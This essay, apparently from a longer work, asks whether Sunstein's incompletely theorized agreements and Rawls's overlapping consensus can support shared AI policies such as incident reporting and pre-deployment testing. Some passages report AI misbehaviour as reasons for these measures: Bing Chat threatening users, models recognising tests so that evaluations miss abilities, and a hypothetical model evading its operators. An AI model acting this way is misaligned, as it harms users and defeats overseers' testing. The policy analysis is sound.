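# Incompletely Theorized Agreements and Overlapping Consensus as a Basis for AI Policy

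## Four AI policies and the people who back them for different reasons

AI policy is the laws, public spending and official standards that governments use to influence how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think AI systems could kill a large part of humanity within decades. Others think this is very unlikely, and some critics say talk of catastrophe distracts from the people AI already harms through fraud or biased decisions. Yet people in all these groups often support the same measures: rules that make developers disclose their safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, tests before release, and public money for research.

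The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement incompletely theorized when people accept a concrete measure without agreeing on why it is right. The philosopher John Rawls used the term overlapping consensus for principles that people with opposed worldviews each affirm for their own moral reasons. Both wrote mainly about moral and political disagreement, but much of the disagreement over AI is about what the technology will do, so it is not obvious that their ideas apply.

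In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the world once it automates AI research. The same month the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity or the internet; they expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by members of both groups. They agreed that developers of the most capable models should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate those models, and that governments should build the expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed, for different reasons, that research is needed into alignment, the problem of training AI systems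 to behave as people intend. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider alignment extremely important because they expect other means of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman, while Kapoor and Narayanan regard it as one useful safeguard among several.

The essay is imperfect evidence that people can agree on policy without sharing beliefs, because the two groups also agreed on much about the near future. None of them thought AI was likely to match top human experts at nearly everything before 2029. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

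*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers similar evidence from a survey of 111 AI experts who had not set out to find common ground. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

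### What the four measures involve

A transparency requirement makes developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) disclose how they assess and limit the models' dangers. The disclosure may go to the public or only to a regulator, and it may cover the company's general safety plan or the test results for one model. Twelve companies published or updated general safety plans for frontier models in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most did so voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

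Incident reporting means that developers, and sometimes the businesses that use their models, tell an authority or the public when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example of what companies can keep private without such reporting. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the fault but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. Nobody came to harm, so a rule limited to actual injuries would not have required Microsoft to report the case.

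In pre-deployment testing, evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's staff, a contractor or an outside body can run the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours adding outside evaluators, partly because they have no commercial ties to the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help would-be weapon makers. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

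With public research funding, governments use taxpayers' money to pay universities, institutes or their own agencies to study how AI models work, how to control them and how often they do harm. Developers do not have to do anything, although some of this research is impossible unless they let researchers examine their models.

### How far expert estimates differ

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on what a survey counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their estimates. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic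 norms. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to 12% assuming governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

Those numbers are high partly because even a very expensive cyberattack that killed no one would count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a far stricter test, in which AI must directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and the chance by 2100 at 2% and 10% respectively. For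 an AI-driven incident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the same panel's median was 62% by 2050, compared with 35% among the general public.

Averages also hide how much individuals disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarizes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero.

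Discussion does not reliably resolve disagreements about AI risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. Afterwards, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

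Experts agree more about who should act than about which risks concern them most. When Saeri and colleagues asked each panellist for three top concerns, only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. But for nearly all the risks, the median panellist held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about the same. The four measures place duties only on these two groups.

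### Values, facts and the standard of evidence

People can disagree about a technology because they rank its expected consequences differently, which is a disagreement about values. They can also disagree about facts, which here include forecasts and claims about cause and effect, and so expect different consequences even when they share values. People who agree on most of this may still differ over how much evidence a government needs before it acts. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) uses a slightly different division, into epistemic, normative and pragmatic disagreements.

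Koçak, Puranam and Truong, in *Why They Disagree* (first circulated in December 2025, revised in September 2026), tried to measure which kind dominates. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and the stated and unstated premises behind each, from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme with many guests from science and technology. The episodes were released between 2018 and March 2026. They sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. Then they paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the pair settled every other point.

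On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims, 25.7% were forecasts, and 11.1% were evaluations. Present facts made up 19.0%, about half of what their share of the premises would predict. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit this pattern. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and they agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

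The dispute over jobs depends even more on prediction, with forecasts making up 47.8% of the roots and evaluations only 6.7%. On AI companionship, speakers also disagreed about what a good human relationship is and whether an artificial one can count. Evaluations made up a third of the disagreements on that topic, though the sample was too small to show that this exceeded their usual share.

One objection is that people seldom state their values on a podcast, so counting what they say understates moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers unstated premises, and that the adversarial collaboration also traced its participants' differences to causal models and forecasts, after months in which hidden values could have surfaced. That reply is fair for the disputes they examined, but another limitation matters more for policy. They compared speakers only within a topic,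 so their counts could not capture disagreement over whether extinction or discrimination deserves attention first, and that disagreement may well be about values.

Time and research can narrow disagreements over forecasts or mechanisms, at least among people willing to revise their views, but disagreements over values call for negotiation or a measure each side can accept for its own reasons.

People who otherwise have much in common disagree about how much evidence AI regulation requires. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, he insisted that regulation be based on empirical evidence. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" against it. Casper and colleagues reply that companies hold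 much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get it. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and acting late can leave people exposed to serious harm.

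Even here the recommendations partly overlap. In their 2024 article, Bommasani and his co-authors also called for model evaluation, incident reporting and investment in risk research. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) treated disagreement among experts as a reason for governments to speed up the production of evidence. But Casper and colleagues point out that the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in evaluation or incident reporting. A person can favour incident reporting as good practice and still oppose a law that requires it.

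### Three imaginary parties

Three terms from decision theory help explain how people with such different estimates can back the same measure. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A prior is the credence they hold before seeing new evidence, such as a model's test results. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

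Suppose a developer is about to release a new frontier model. An alarmed party thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that its release would lead to a catastrophe unless someone takes precautions. A sceptic puts the chance at 2%. An advocate for people whom AI harms today works on fraud and discrimination and has no settled view. These illustrative numbers concern a single model, so they are not comparable with survey answers about the whole century.

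Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a precaution would certainly prevent it. Without the precaution, the alarmed party expects a loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20 units, and the sceptic expects 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the precaution itself causes a loss of 1 unit, both want it, even though their probability estimates differ tenfold. If it causes a loss of 10, only the alarmed party does. They disagree whenever that loss is between 2 and 20 units. This gives some reason to expect agreement on disclosure rules sooner than on a halt to development. The calculation assumes that both parties trust the precaution to work and assign the same loss to the catastrophe. A sceptic who thought the precaution had only a 50% chance of working would accept a loss of at most 1 unit for it.

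The advocate's reasoning hardly involves the 20% or the 2%. Saeri and colleagues list privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud among the harms that already affect people daily, so the advocate puts the probability of harm close to 1 and asks who suffers it and how much. Disclosure would help the advocate find out whether a developer checked its model for bias. Public research money could pay for counting victims, which companies have little reason to do. The alarmed party wants the same disclosure to learn whether a developer can control what it is building, and the sceptic accepts it because it costs little and might show that the fears are exaggerated.

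If each of the three drafted the rules alone, the rules would differ. For incident reporting, the alarmed party would want a report when a model tried to evade its operators during a test, even if nothing came of it. The advocate would want one when a lender's AI system turned down applicants because of their race, a case with no bearing on catastrophe. The sceptic would prefer a short list of proven harms and a form that takes an hour to fill in. All three could support a bill that refers only to "serious incidents", but the regulator would then have to decide which of these cases a company must report.

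## Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements

Sunstein's Tanner Lectures at Harvard, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), ask how a legal system can work when the people in it disagree about basic values. He answers that they mostly leave those disagreements alone and agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), an article in the Harvard Law Review, adds that people who disagree about something abstract move to a more particular question.

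Sunstein defines a subject as completely theorized only if a person accepts both a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a concrete conclusion. Hardly anyone does this. People can also join an agreement without having a theory at all, just as they can know that snow melts without knowing why.

One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have obligations to species or to nature as such. Others want to keep ecosystems stable, and still others hope that obscure species will provide medicines. All of them can support a law that protects endangered species. However, tissue samples in a freezer might satisfy someone who cares only about medicines, but not someone who thinks it wrong to let a species die out. Such differences matter most when protection becomes expensive, as supporters of the American Endangered Species Act of 1973 found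 within a few years.

### What an agreement can leave open

People often agree on an abstract principle but disagree about its applications. They may agree that murder is wrong, for example, but disagree about abortion. Sunstein says legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible", "reasonable" or "a margin of safety". Officials who took no part in the bargain must then decide what the words require. Constitutions contain many such agreements, which *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) calls crucial to constitution-making.

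"AI should be safe" is an agreement on an abstract principle. The alarmed party, the sceptic and the advocate from the earlier example could all sign it without committing to anything. One could read it as a ban on any model whose developer cannot prove it harmless, and another as a reminder that ordinary product liability law applies.

People can also agree on a mid-level principle without agreeing on the theory that justifies it or on how it applies to particular cases. For example, people with different theories of equality may all accept that government must not discriminate by race, yet disagree about affirmative action, or about whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe. Similarly, people may accept that developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, yet disagree about whether the purpose is to prevent extinction or to protect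 consumers, and about whether a small update to an existing model needs new tests.

Sunstein is most interested in cases where people agree on a particular outcome and on a low-level reason for it. He notes that Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstractions and disagree about particulars. "Low-level" is a relative term, like "big" or "old". People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to the driver in court, without having much of a theory of punishment. When Sunstein gave the lectures, judges could decline to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected a right to abortion, out of respect for precedent or out of concern for privacy or women's equality. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after its membership had changed.

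A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days is one of these agreements on outcomes. The alarmed party and the sceptic can both accept the low-level reason for it, that an authority cannot respond to a failure it has not heard about. But only the deadline is fully concrete, because "serious" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable".

Sunstein thinks officials can often fill such gaps by analogy. They start with a case that the law obviously covers and find a modest principle that explains why it does. Then they ask whether the same principle covers the new case.

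Sunstein illustrates this with the case of Smith, who offered a gun in exchange for cocaine. A federal statute imposed a thirty-year minimum sentence for using a firearm in connection with a drug sale, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether bartering a gun counted as using it. The majority said it did, because putting a gun into circulation among criminals is also dangerous. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, partly because Smith had not threatened to shoot anyone, and Sunstein agrees with him. Neither side needed a theory of punishment, but they still disagreed. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether a near miss during a test is relevantly similar to the accidents that a reporting law obviously covers.

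### The Sentencing Commission

Sunstein's most detailed example of agreement without theory is the work of the US Sentencing Commission. Congress created it in 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges, who were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. Some people urged the seven commissioners to base sentences on what offenders deserve, which meant ranking crimes by severity. The commissioners disagreed about the ranking, and Sunstein thinks sentences could have kept rising as one commissioner after another insisted that the crime under discussion was worse than those already ranked. Others favoured deterrence, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to the amount of crime.

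The Commission decided to start from the sentences that judges had typically given, and to give specific reasons where it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, a commissioner who later joined the Supreme Court, described this and other bargains in *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines and the Key Compromises Upon Which They Rest* (1988). Asked why the Commission had not worked out a rational system from first principles, he said "we couldn't," because too many good arguments pointed in opposite directions.

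The Commission had tried to agree on abstractions first. According to a document in a reprint volume from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (1992), the Commission resolved in December 1986 that its guidelines would include a statement of principles. Punishments were to reduce crime efficiently through deterrence and incapacitation, and also to match the seriousness of the offence and the offender's blameworthiness. The document acknowledged that these two aims sometimes call for different sentences. Tax evasion is hard to detect, for example, so deterring it might take a harsher punishment than the offender deserves.

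One commissioner, Paul Robinson, dismissed the statement in a later draft as a collection of "all known sentencing platitudes" and was glad that the final version dropped it. But he thought relying on past practice was no better. In *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* (1987), he imagines a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his own habit. One judge gives him a long prison term to deter other sellers. Another gives him a very short one followed by treatment, so that he no longer needs to sell. Each sentence has a sensible purpose, but the average of the two is too short to deter anyone and provides no treatment.

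A compromise over AI could fail in the same way. Suppose one party wants a two-year pause in development so that researchers can finish safety work, and another wants no pause. A two-month pause might delay useful products and still leave the research unfinished. Incident reporting is less prone to this problem because the same report can serve several purposes.

Robinson also denied that the Commission had followed past practice. About half of federal offenders had been receiving fines, probation or other penalties short of prison, while the guidelines prescribed prison in all but the most minor cases. The averages came from offenders whom judges had sent to prison, presumably the worst cases. Oddly, the guidelines permitted the same sentence for drug trafficking as for breaking a law that protects wild horses and burros. Commissions in Minnesota and Washington had chosen purposes for punishment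 and derived sentences from them, so Breyer's "we couldn't" does not hold for every such commission.

Sunstein grants that the Commission may have built ignorance, confusion or prejudice into its guidelines. The compromise still produced rules that judges could use. The guidelines took effect in November 1987 and bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Breyer, made them advisory. Taylor, in *How to End Interbranch Warfare On Criminal Sentencing*, thought the advisory system might work reasonably well if higher courts kept sentences consistent.

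### The argument for low-level reasons, and Dworkin's objection

Sunstein's simplest argument is that judges must decide many cases, whether or not they share a philosophy, and would never finish if they had to settle the foundations of law first. He also thinks judges show people respect by leaving their deepest convictions alone. For example, a judge could vote to uphold *Roe* without telling opponents of abortion that a fetus is not a human being.

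Narrow reasons also help the losing side. Sunstein writes that the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because their wider view may still prevail in another case. Narrow reasons leave room to learn as well. American courts came to treat sex discrimination as similar to race discrimination, and Sunstein thinks such changes would be harder for a legal system that had already settled on a complete theory of equality.

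Sunstein is also wary of judges acting as theorists. In *Earl Warren Is Dead*, published in The New Republic, he draws on the judge Learned Hand to observe that judges tend to be fairly well-off lawyers with no training in moral theory, and that their deepest commitments may be wrong.

Sunstein later called this style of judging minimalism. Its best-known opponent is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. According to Sunstein's *Virtues and Verdicts* in The New Republic, Dworkin wants judges to choose the principle that shows earlier decisions in their most attractive light, which requires serious moral reasoning. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules who works out a comprehensive theory of each area of law. Ordinary judges lack the time to do this, but Dworkin thought they were doing part of the same job.

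In the Tanner Lectures, Sunstein describes how Dworkin could object to low-level reasoning. A judge who says two cases are alike is relying on a principle, which may be mistaken or conflict with other decisions. To find out, the judge has to test the principle against more and more cases, and in doing so moves towards a general theory. Judges who never do this may produce one sensible body of law on race, another on sex and another on disability, with no good reason for the differences among them.

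Sunstein agrees that judges sometimes have to move to a more general principle to decide a case justly, or to decide it at all. But he denies that an ordinary judge is a Hercules with less time. Judges inherit decisions that many people made over many years, and anyone who tried to fit them all into one theory would have to discard a large number. He also thinks that courts' legitimate authority depends on their place among democratic institutions, not on consistency. He admits that under his approach, results can depend on the order in which cases happen to arrive.

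This is a good answer for courts, where precedent gives judges a common starting point even when they share no theory, but it does not show that their decisions are right. Sunstein says that a law forbidding anyone under twenty to work would be unjust and inefficient even if everyone agreed on its meaning. He also thinks people should make an exception and openly challenge convictions that deny the basic dignity of all human beings or rest on demonstrable errors of fact or logic.

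### Legislatures

Sunstein's argument is weaker for legislatures and agencies, which make most AI policy. He says judges should presume against invoking broad theories, but he doesn't extend that presumption to democratic politics. Large ideas about justice drove the New Deal and the women's movement, and voters can reasonably ask a legislator why a law is right. Sunstein still thinks agreements on particular outcomes have an important place in democratic politics. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, goes further and recommends the method as a way for societies to make progress over time.

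Unlike a court, which has to rule for one side or the other, a legislature can decline to act. The need for a decision can therefore justify an incompletely theorized agreement on AI only if delay would do harm. Legislators also have no precedents that all of them must accept. One who compares AI to electricity and another who compares it to nuclear weapons can both reason carefully by analogy and recommend opposite policies.

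People who lose a vote on a statute usually lose more than people who lose a lawsuit, because the statute applies to everyone and may last for decades. But its drafters can limit what the losers have to concede. Someone who doubts that AI threatens human survival could more easily accept an incident-reporting law if its preamble did not declare that it does. Of Sunstein's arguments, those about time and respect carry over best to legislation. Legislators are busy too, and he thinks ordinary citizens have even more reason than judges to avoid unnecessary fights over fundamental commitments.

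Dworkin's worry about inconsistency also applies to statutes. One law might require developers to publish their test results, and another might require them to protect information that would help attackers. People could support both for modest reasons. If a test then reveals a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon, someone has to decide whether openness or security matters more, and the reasons that got the two laws passed may not provide an answer.

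Legislators can leave such questions to an agency. Sunstein recommends delegation where circumstances change quickly, and points out that a statutory limit on emissions from coal-fired power plants would soon become outdated. A list of dangerous abilities to test for would probably age even faster, whereas a reporting deadline could stay in the statute for years. But he adds that lawmakers can most safely do without firm rules when they largely agree with the people who will apply the law. Parties that back an AI bill for different reasons cannot all agree with the regulator to that extent. A legislator who accepts the word "serious" because the current regulator is cautious may see a sceptic appointed after the next election.

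## Rawls's overlapping consensus and the modus vivendi

Two groups may agree on a law while neither is strong enough to get its way alone, then stop agreeing once one becomes strong enough. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes a kind of agreement that would survive such a change in power and last for generations.

Rawls's overlapping consensus is an agreement on what justice requires of a society's main political, social and economic institutions, which he calls its basic structure, so it is broader than agreement on a single law. It would settle, for example, that everyone has freedom of conscience and that nobody may own slaves.

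The people who have to agree hold different comprehensive doctrines, which are religious, philosophical or moral views about what is valuable in life as a whole. Rawls thinks people in a free society will always disagree about these doctrines, and that a government could make everyone accept the same one only through oppression. He therefore does not derive his principles from any of them, even the liberalism of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill, because Kant's autonomy and Mill's individuality are ideals for the whole of life that many citizens do not share. Rawls starts instead from ideas he thinks are already familiar in a democracy, such as the idea that society should be a fair system of cooperation among free and equal people.

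Rawls compares the principles in an overlapping consensus to theorems that people with opposed doctrines can each derive from their own moral premises, without accepting one another's reasons. In his main example, some citizens accept the basic liberties because their religion teaches that faith must be free. Others derive the same liberties from a moral philosophy like Kant's or Mill's. The rest have no doctrine that covers everything, but they think political values such as fairness and equal liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

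Some familiar views may not fit within an overlapping consensus. Rawls doubts that all utilitarians, who judge institutions by total or average welfare, could join it, because they might find that restricting a few people's liberties would raise the total. Many citizens of democracies are likely to remain utilitarians, so he hopes that they can revise their view to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that a libertarian theory such as Robert Nozick's doesn't meet Rawls's criteria for a liberal conception of justice, because it does not guarantee everyone the means to make use of their freedoms.

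### The change-of-power test

Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each party keeps only while its interests and the balance of power favour keeping it. His example is a treaty between two rival states. Prudent negotiators make sure neither state would gain by breaking the treaty, and both may observe it for years, partly to protect their reputations. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

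Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century were in a similar position. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they accepted toleration, they did so because neither side could impose its faith, and either side would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant.

Rawls's test is therefore whether each group would continue to support the agreement if that group became strong enough to do without the others. The citizens in his main example would, because each group thinks the basic liberties are right in themselves. Rawls accepts that a stable democracy can also contain groups that fail the test because they would impose their religion if they could, as long as they are small minorities and likely to remain so.

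The test changes the groups' power but keeps their views fixed. Rawls says the agreement will hold as long as people do not revise the doctrines that led them to it. If the religious citizens came to believe that toleration was sinful, they might withdraw their support even though they had given it on moral grounds. This limitation is serious for AI policy because a new model or an accident could change people's beliefs about how dangerous AI is well before the next election.

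### How a modus vivendi can become a consensus

Rawls expects critics to call an overlapping consensus utopian, and he answers with the history of toleration. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. He imagines citizens accepting liberal institutions with the same reluctance, and asks how later generations could come to support those institutions on principle.

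Part of Rawls's answer is that most people's religious and moral views are fairly loose. People have never worked out whether their political principles follow from those views, merely fit with them or contradict them. They can therefore come to value political institutions before they settle the question. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their religious or moral views and keep the institutions.

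Rawls also explains why citizens would value constitutional guarantees. Once a constitution guarantees freedom of worship, nobody has to fear that the next majority will ban their church, so citizens have less reason to treat each election as a fight for survival. They learn to compromise and to argue in terms that others can follow. As each group sees the others keep to the rules, it trusts them more and becomes more willing to do the same. Rawls suggests that people find it hard to keep believing that those they have long cooperated with on fair terms are damned.

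Rawls calls this a conjecture and grants that it needs some historical luck. Support for an AI rule might grow in a similar way. A company that at first reported incidents only because the law required it might find its competitors' reports useful and come to think that every developer owes the public this information. But the change Rawls describes takes generations, and some of the people most worried about AI expect a catastrophe within decades or sooner.

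In later work Rawls conceded that even citizens of a just society would disagree about justice itself, as well as about religion and the good life. He therefore allowed for more than one acceptable conception of justice in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and its later editions. *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* (2026) describes the consensus as agreement on a family of liberal conceptions. All of them protect the basic liberties, give these liberties special priority and guarantee everyone the means to use them, but they may differ on, for example, how large a minimum income should be.

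The philosopher Paul Weithman argues that this concession requires a different account of stability. Rawls's earlier argument relied on something like a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's choice is the best reply to everyone else's. If everyone else supported a particular conception of justice, each citizen would do best to support it too. That argument fails when citizens favour different conceptions, compromise and change their minds, because they can hardly predict one another's choices well enough to find a best reply.

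Weithman proposes a weaker condition. Suppose each citizen expects all the others to support some conception in the liberal family, without knowing which. The consensus is stable if no citizen then has a good reason to support anything outside the family. The society may move between liberal conceptions but will not leave the family. Weithman does not show that citizens would in fact have the desires this requires, and he says that without such an argument the condition only labels what remains to be proved.

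The weaker condition is useful for thinking about legislation. One government might give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and the next might give them 30. If no party with a chance of winning wanted to abolish reporting, the agreement would be stable in Weithman's sense even though the deadline kept changing.

### Agreement on principles and agreement on particulars

The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) presents Rawls's overlapping consensus and Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements as two ways to make progress in law when philosophers cannot settle their deepest disputes. Rawls wants agreement on principles, while Sunstein wants agreement on particular outcomes. Rawls's citizens all accept freedom of religion but still disagree about where to draw the line between church and state. In Sunstein's example from labour law, people agree that the law should protect unions from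 certain kinds of coercion by employers, but for different reasons. Some see unions as democratic, while others think they keep industrial peace or protect basic rights.

Sunstein doubts that real democracies rest on the kind of agreement Rawls describes. He says that people disagree about what is right as well as what is good, and that many distrust abstractions altogether. Rawls's concession about justice partly answers this objection, but his account still requires citizens to share a good deal of political theory.

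Rawls also requires each group to support the principles on moral grounds, while Sunstein's definition does not. Suppose a charity supports mandatory testing of AI models because it wants to prevent deaths, and a large developer supports it because smaller rivals could not afford the tests. Both say publicly that testing finds dangerous faults. They have an incompletely theorized agreement, but not a small-scale analogue of an overlapping consensus, because the developer's real reason is commercial. If testing became cheap, the developer would lose its reason to support the law, while the charity would have a stronger one.

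### Whether citizens must share reasons

Rawls lets people affirm the principles for private reasons, but he wants them to defend important political decisions with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. This requirement is called public reason. Philosophers who endorse some version of it disagree about how much the reasons must have in common.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* uses two imaginary citizens, Albert and Betty, to explain the dispute over whether citizens must accept a law for the same reasons. On the strictest view, which Jürgen Habermas may hold, they must. Rawls seems to allow Albert to support the law because it promotes equality of opportunity and Betty because it protects religious freedom, provided that everyone recognizes both as relevant considerations. Philosophers call both of these views consensus views. Defenders of convergence,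 including Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, think that a law can be justified to Albert by his religion and to Betty by hers, even if neither gives any weight to the other's reason.

Vallier (2010) defends the convergence view in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* holds that a person's reasons need only be intelligible to others, and argues that this shows more respect for people's integrity and the diversity of their beliefs. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* also defends the view, but acknowledges that most political liberals reject it.

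The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Quong's objection, which concerns sincerity. If Betty thinks Albert's religion is false, she can regard the law as justified to him only if she believes that a false doctrine can give him a good reason, which is itself a controversial philosophical claim. Other critics say that convergence makes laws harder to interpret. This second objection clearly applies to a law on "serious incidents". A regulator deciding whether a biased lending decision counts will get little help from the law's purpose if its supporters had no purpose in common.

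However, agreement on AI measures may not need the convergence view. In the earlier example, the sceptic thinks mass death is unlikely but does not deny that preventing it would be a good reason for a law. The sceptic and the alarmed party can also recognize the advocate's aim of stopping discrimination as a good reason. The parties' values may therefore meet Rawls's looser standard, but he would let them rely on scientific conclusions only where these are uncontroversial.

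Shared reasons are also meant to give citizens confidence in one another. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin, 2023) uses a simple game to explain the problem of mutual confidence. Two people each choose whether to act justly. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both do and 1 if neither does. If only one does, that person gets 0 and the other gets 2.

Let *p* be the probability that the other person acts justly. Acting justly has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and acting unjustly has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Acting justly is better only if *p* is greater than one half. So even people who would prefer a just society to one they could exploit need some assurance that others will do their part.

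On Rawls's account, citizens provide this assurance when they publicly justify their decisions by shared values. Critics reply that people can talk this way without meaning it. In the game, a person who intends to act unjustly gets 2 if the other acts justly and 1 otherwise, and so has reason to use the same reassuring language. Thrasher and Vallier (2013), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, conclude that public reason is a fragile source of assurance. They also argue, as Hédoin explains, that people may mistake an occasional error for bad faith and retaliate, until hardly anyone follows the rules.

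Hédoin answers that an appeal to shared values can be reliable within a political community whose members all understand it in the same way and know that the others do, but concedes that even a few unreasonable members could make it unreliable. People in AI policy who suspect each other's motives are far from being such a community. A regulator's power to inspect a developer's records would probably reassure them more than an appeal to public safety.

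### The defence of self-interested agreement

Rawls may also have been too pessimistic about agreements that rest on self-interest. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that a democracy can be a stable modus vivendi, and that Rawls's comparison with a treaty is misleading. A democratic constitution creates a government and sets the rules by which groups gain and lose control of it, whereas a treaty creates no government over the states that sign it, and their power rises and falls for reasons outside its terms. Citizens who accept the constitution know they will sometimes be out of power, but they can still have a selfish reason to accept it if they expect to do better over their lifetimes with democracy than without it.

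Basu draws on formal work by the political scientists Adam Przeworski, Barry Weingast and others to explain why a group that has won power would give it up. A leader cannot overturn a constitution alone. If most citizens would resist, the attempt will probably fail and leave the leader much worse off. Citizens have a selfish reason to resist even when the leader is attacking somebody else's rights, because the victims would otherwise have no reason to help them later. This deterrent works only if citizens broadly agree on what counts as a violation and expect one another to resist.

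Basu concludes that self-interested people can show the restraint and concern for others that Rawls thought only moral principle could reliably produce. The argument establishes less than it may seem to, because a democracy counts as self-enforcing only if every important group already has enough reason to obey the rules. Basu shows that such a democracy can survive changes of power and explains what sustains it, but accepts that unexpected events can destroy the incentives to obey.

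A more important limitation for AI policy is that these incentives protect the constitution but not the ordinary laws passed under it. A party that wins an election and repeals a testing requirement has not violated the constitution, so citizens have no such violation to resist. A democracy can therefore be stable even if its AI laws change with every government.

Self-interest could still protect some of those laws. A sceptical party might keep an incident-reporting law because it expects to lose power eventually, and would then want people outside the government to have access to the reported information. This safeguard is weaker than the one Basu describes, since nobody would punish the party for repealing the law, but it doesn't require the party to come to share anyone else's fears.

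### AI rules as ordinary legislation

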